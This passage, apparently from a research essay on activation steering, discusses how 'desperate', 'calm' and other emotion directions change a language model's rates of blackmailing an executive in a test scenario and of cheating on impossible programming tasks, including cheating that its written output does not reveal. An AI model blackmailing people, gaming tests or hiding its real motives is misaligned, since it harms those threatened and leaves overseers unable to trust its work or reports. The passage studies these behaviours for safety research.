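| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

In a separate set of programming tasks that the model could not honestly complete, steering it from one extreme of "desperate" to the other raised its rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. In one example with moderate steering, the model cheated but showed no desperation in what it wrote, so a researcher who relied on its words would have missed the cause.

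These effects are far larger than the human ones. But a direction that controls behaviour when researchers add it may normally have little effect. When Gilg and colleagues removed Gemma's preference direction, the model's choices hardly changed. Steering away from "desperate" differs from removing it, because steering can push the activations below any level they would normally reach.

Sofroniew and colleagues have some evidence about normal behaviour. They wrote six versions of the blackmail scenario, and "desperate" readings were generally higher in the versions that led to more blackmail, even before the model began to reply. But there were only six versions, and they also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the blackmail came from the desperation.

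The effects of steering also don't follow the directions' labels in any simple way. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend only on whether the emotion is pleasant. Adding a little anger increased blackmail, but adding a lot made the model tell the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to threaten the executive with. Steering also doesn't show that a probe is a better measure than a self-report, because Martorell and Bianchi found that steering can change self-reports too.

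A more informative experiment would keep the scenario the same and hold the reading on the "desperate" direction at its level in an uneventful conversation. If blackmail fell from 22% to around 2%, that would mean the direction normally causes most of the blackmail. If the rate stayed close to 22%, desperation could make the model blackmail someone but wouldn't be the usual reason it does.
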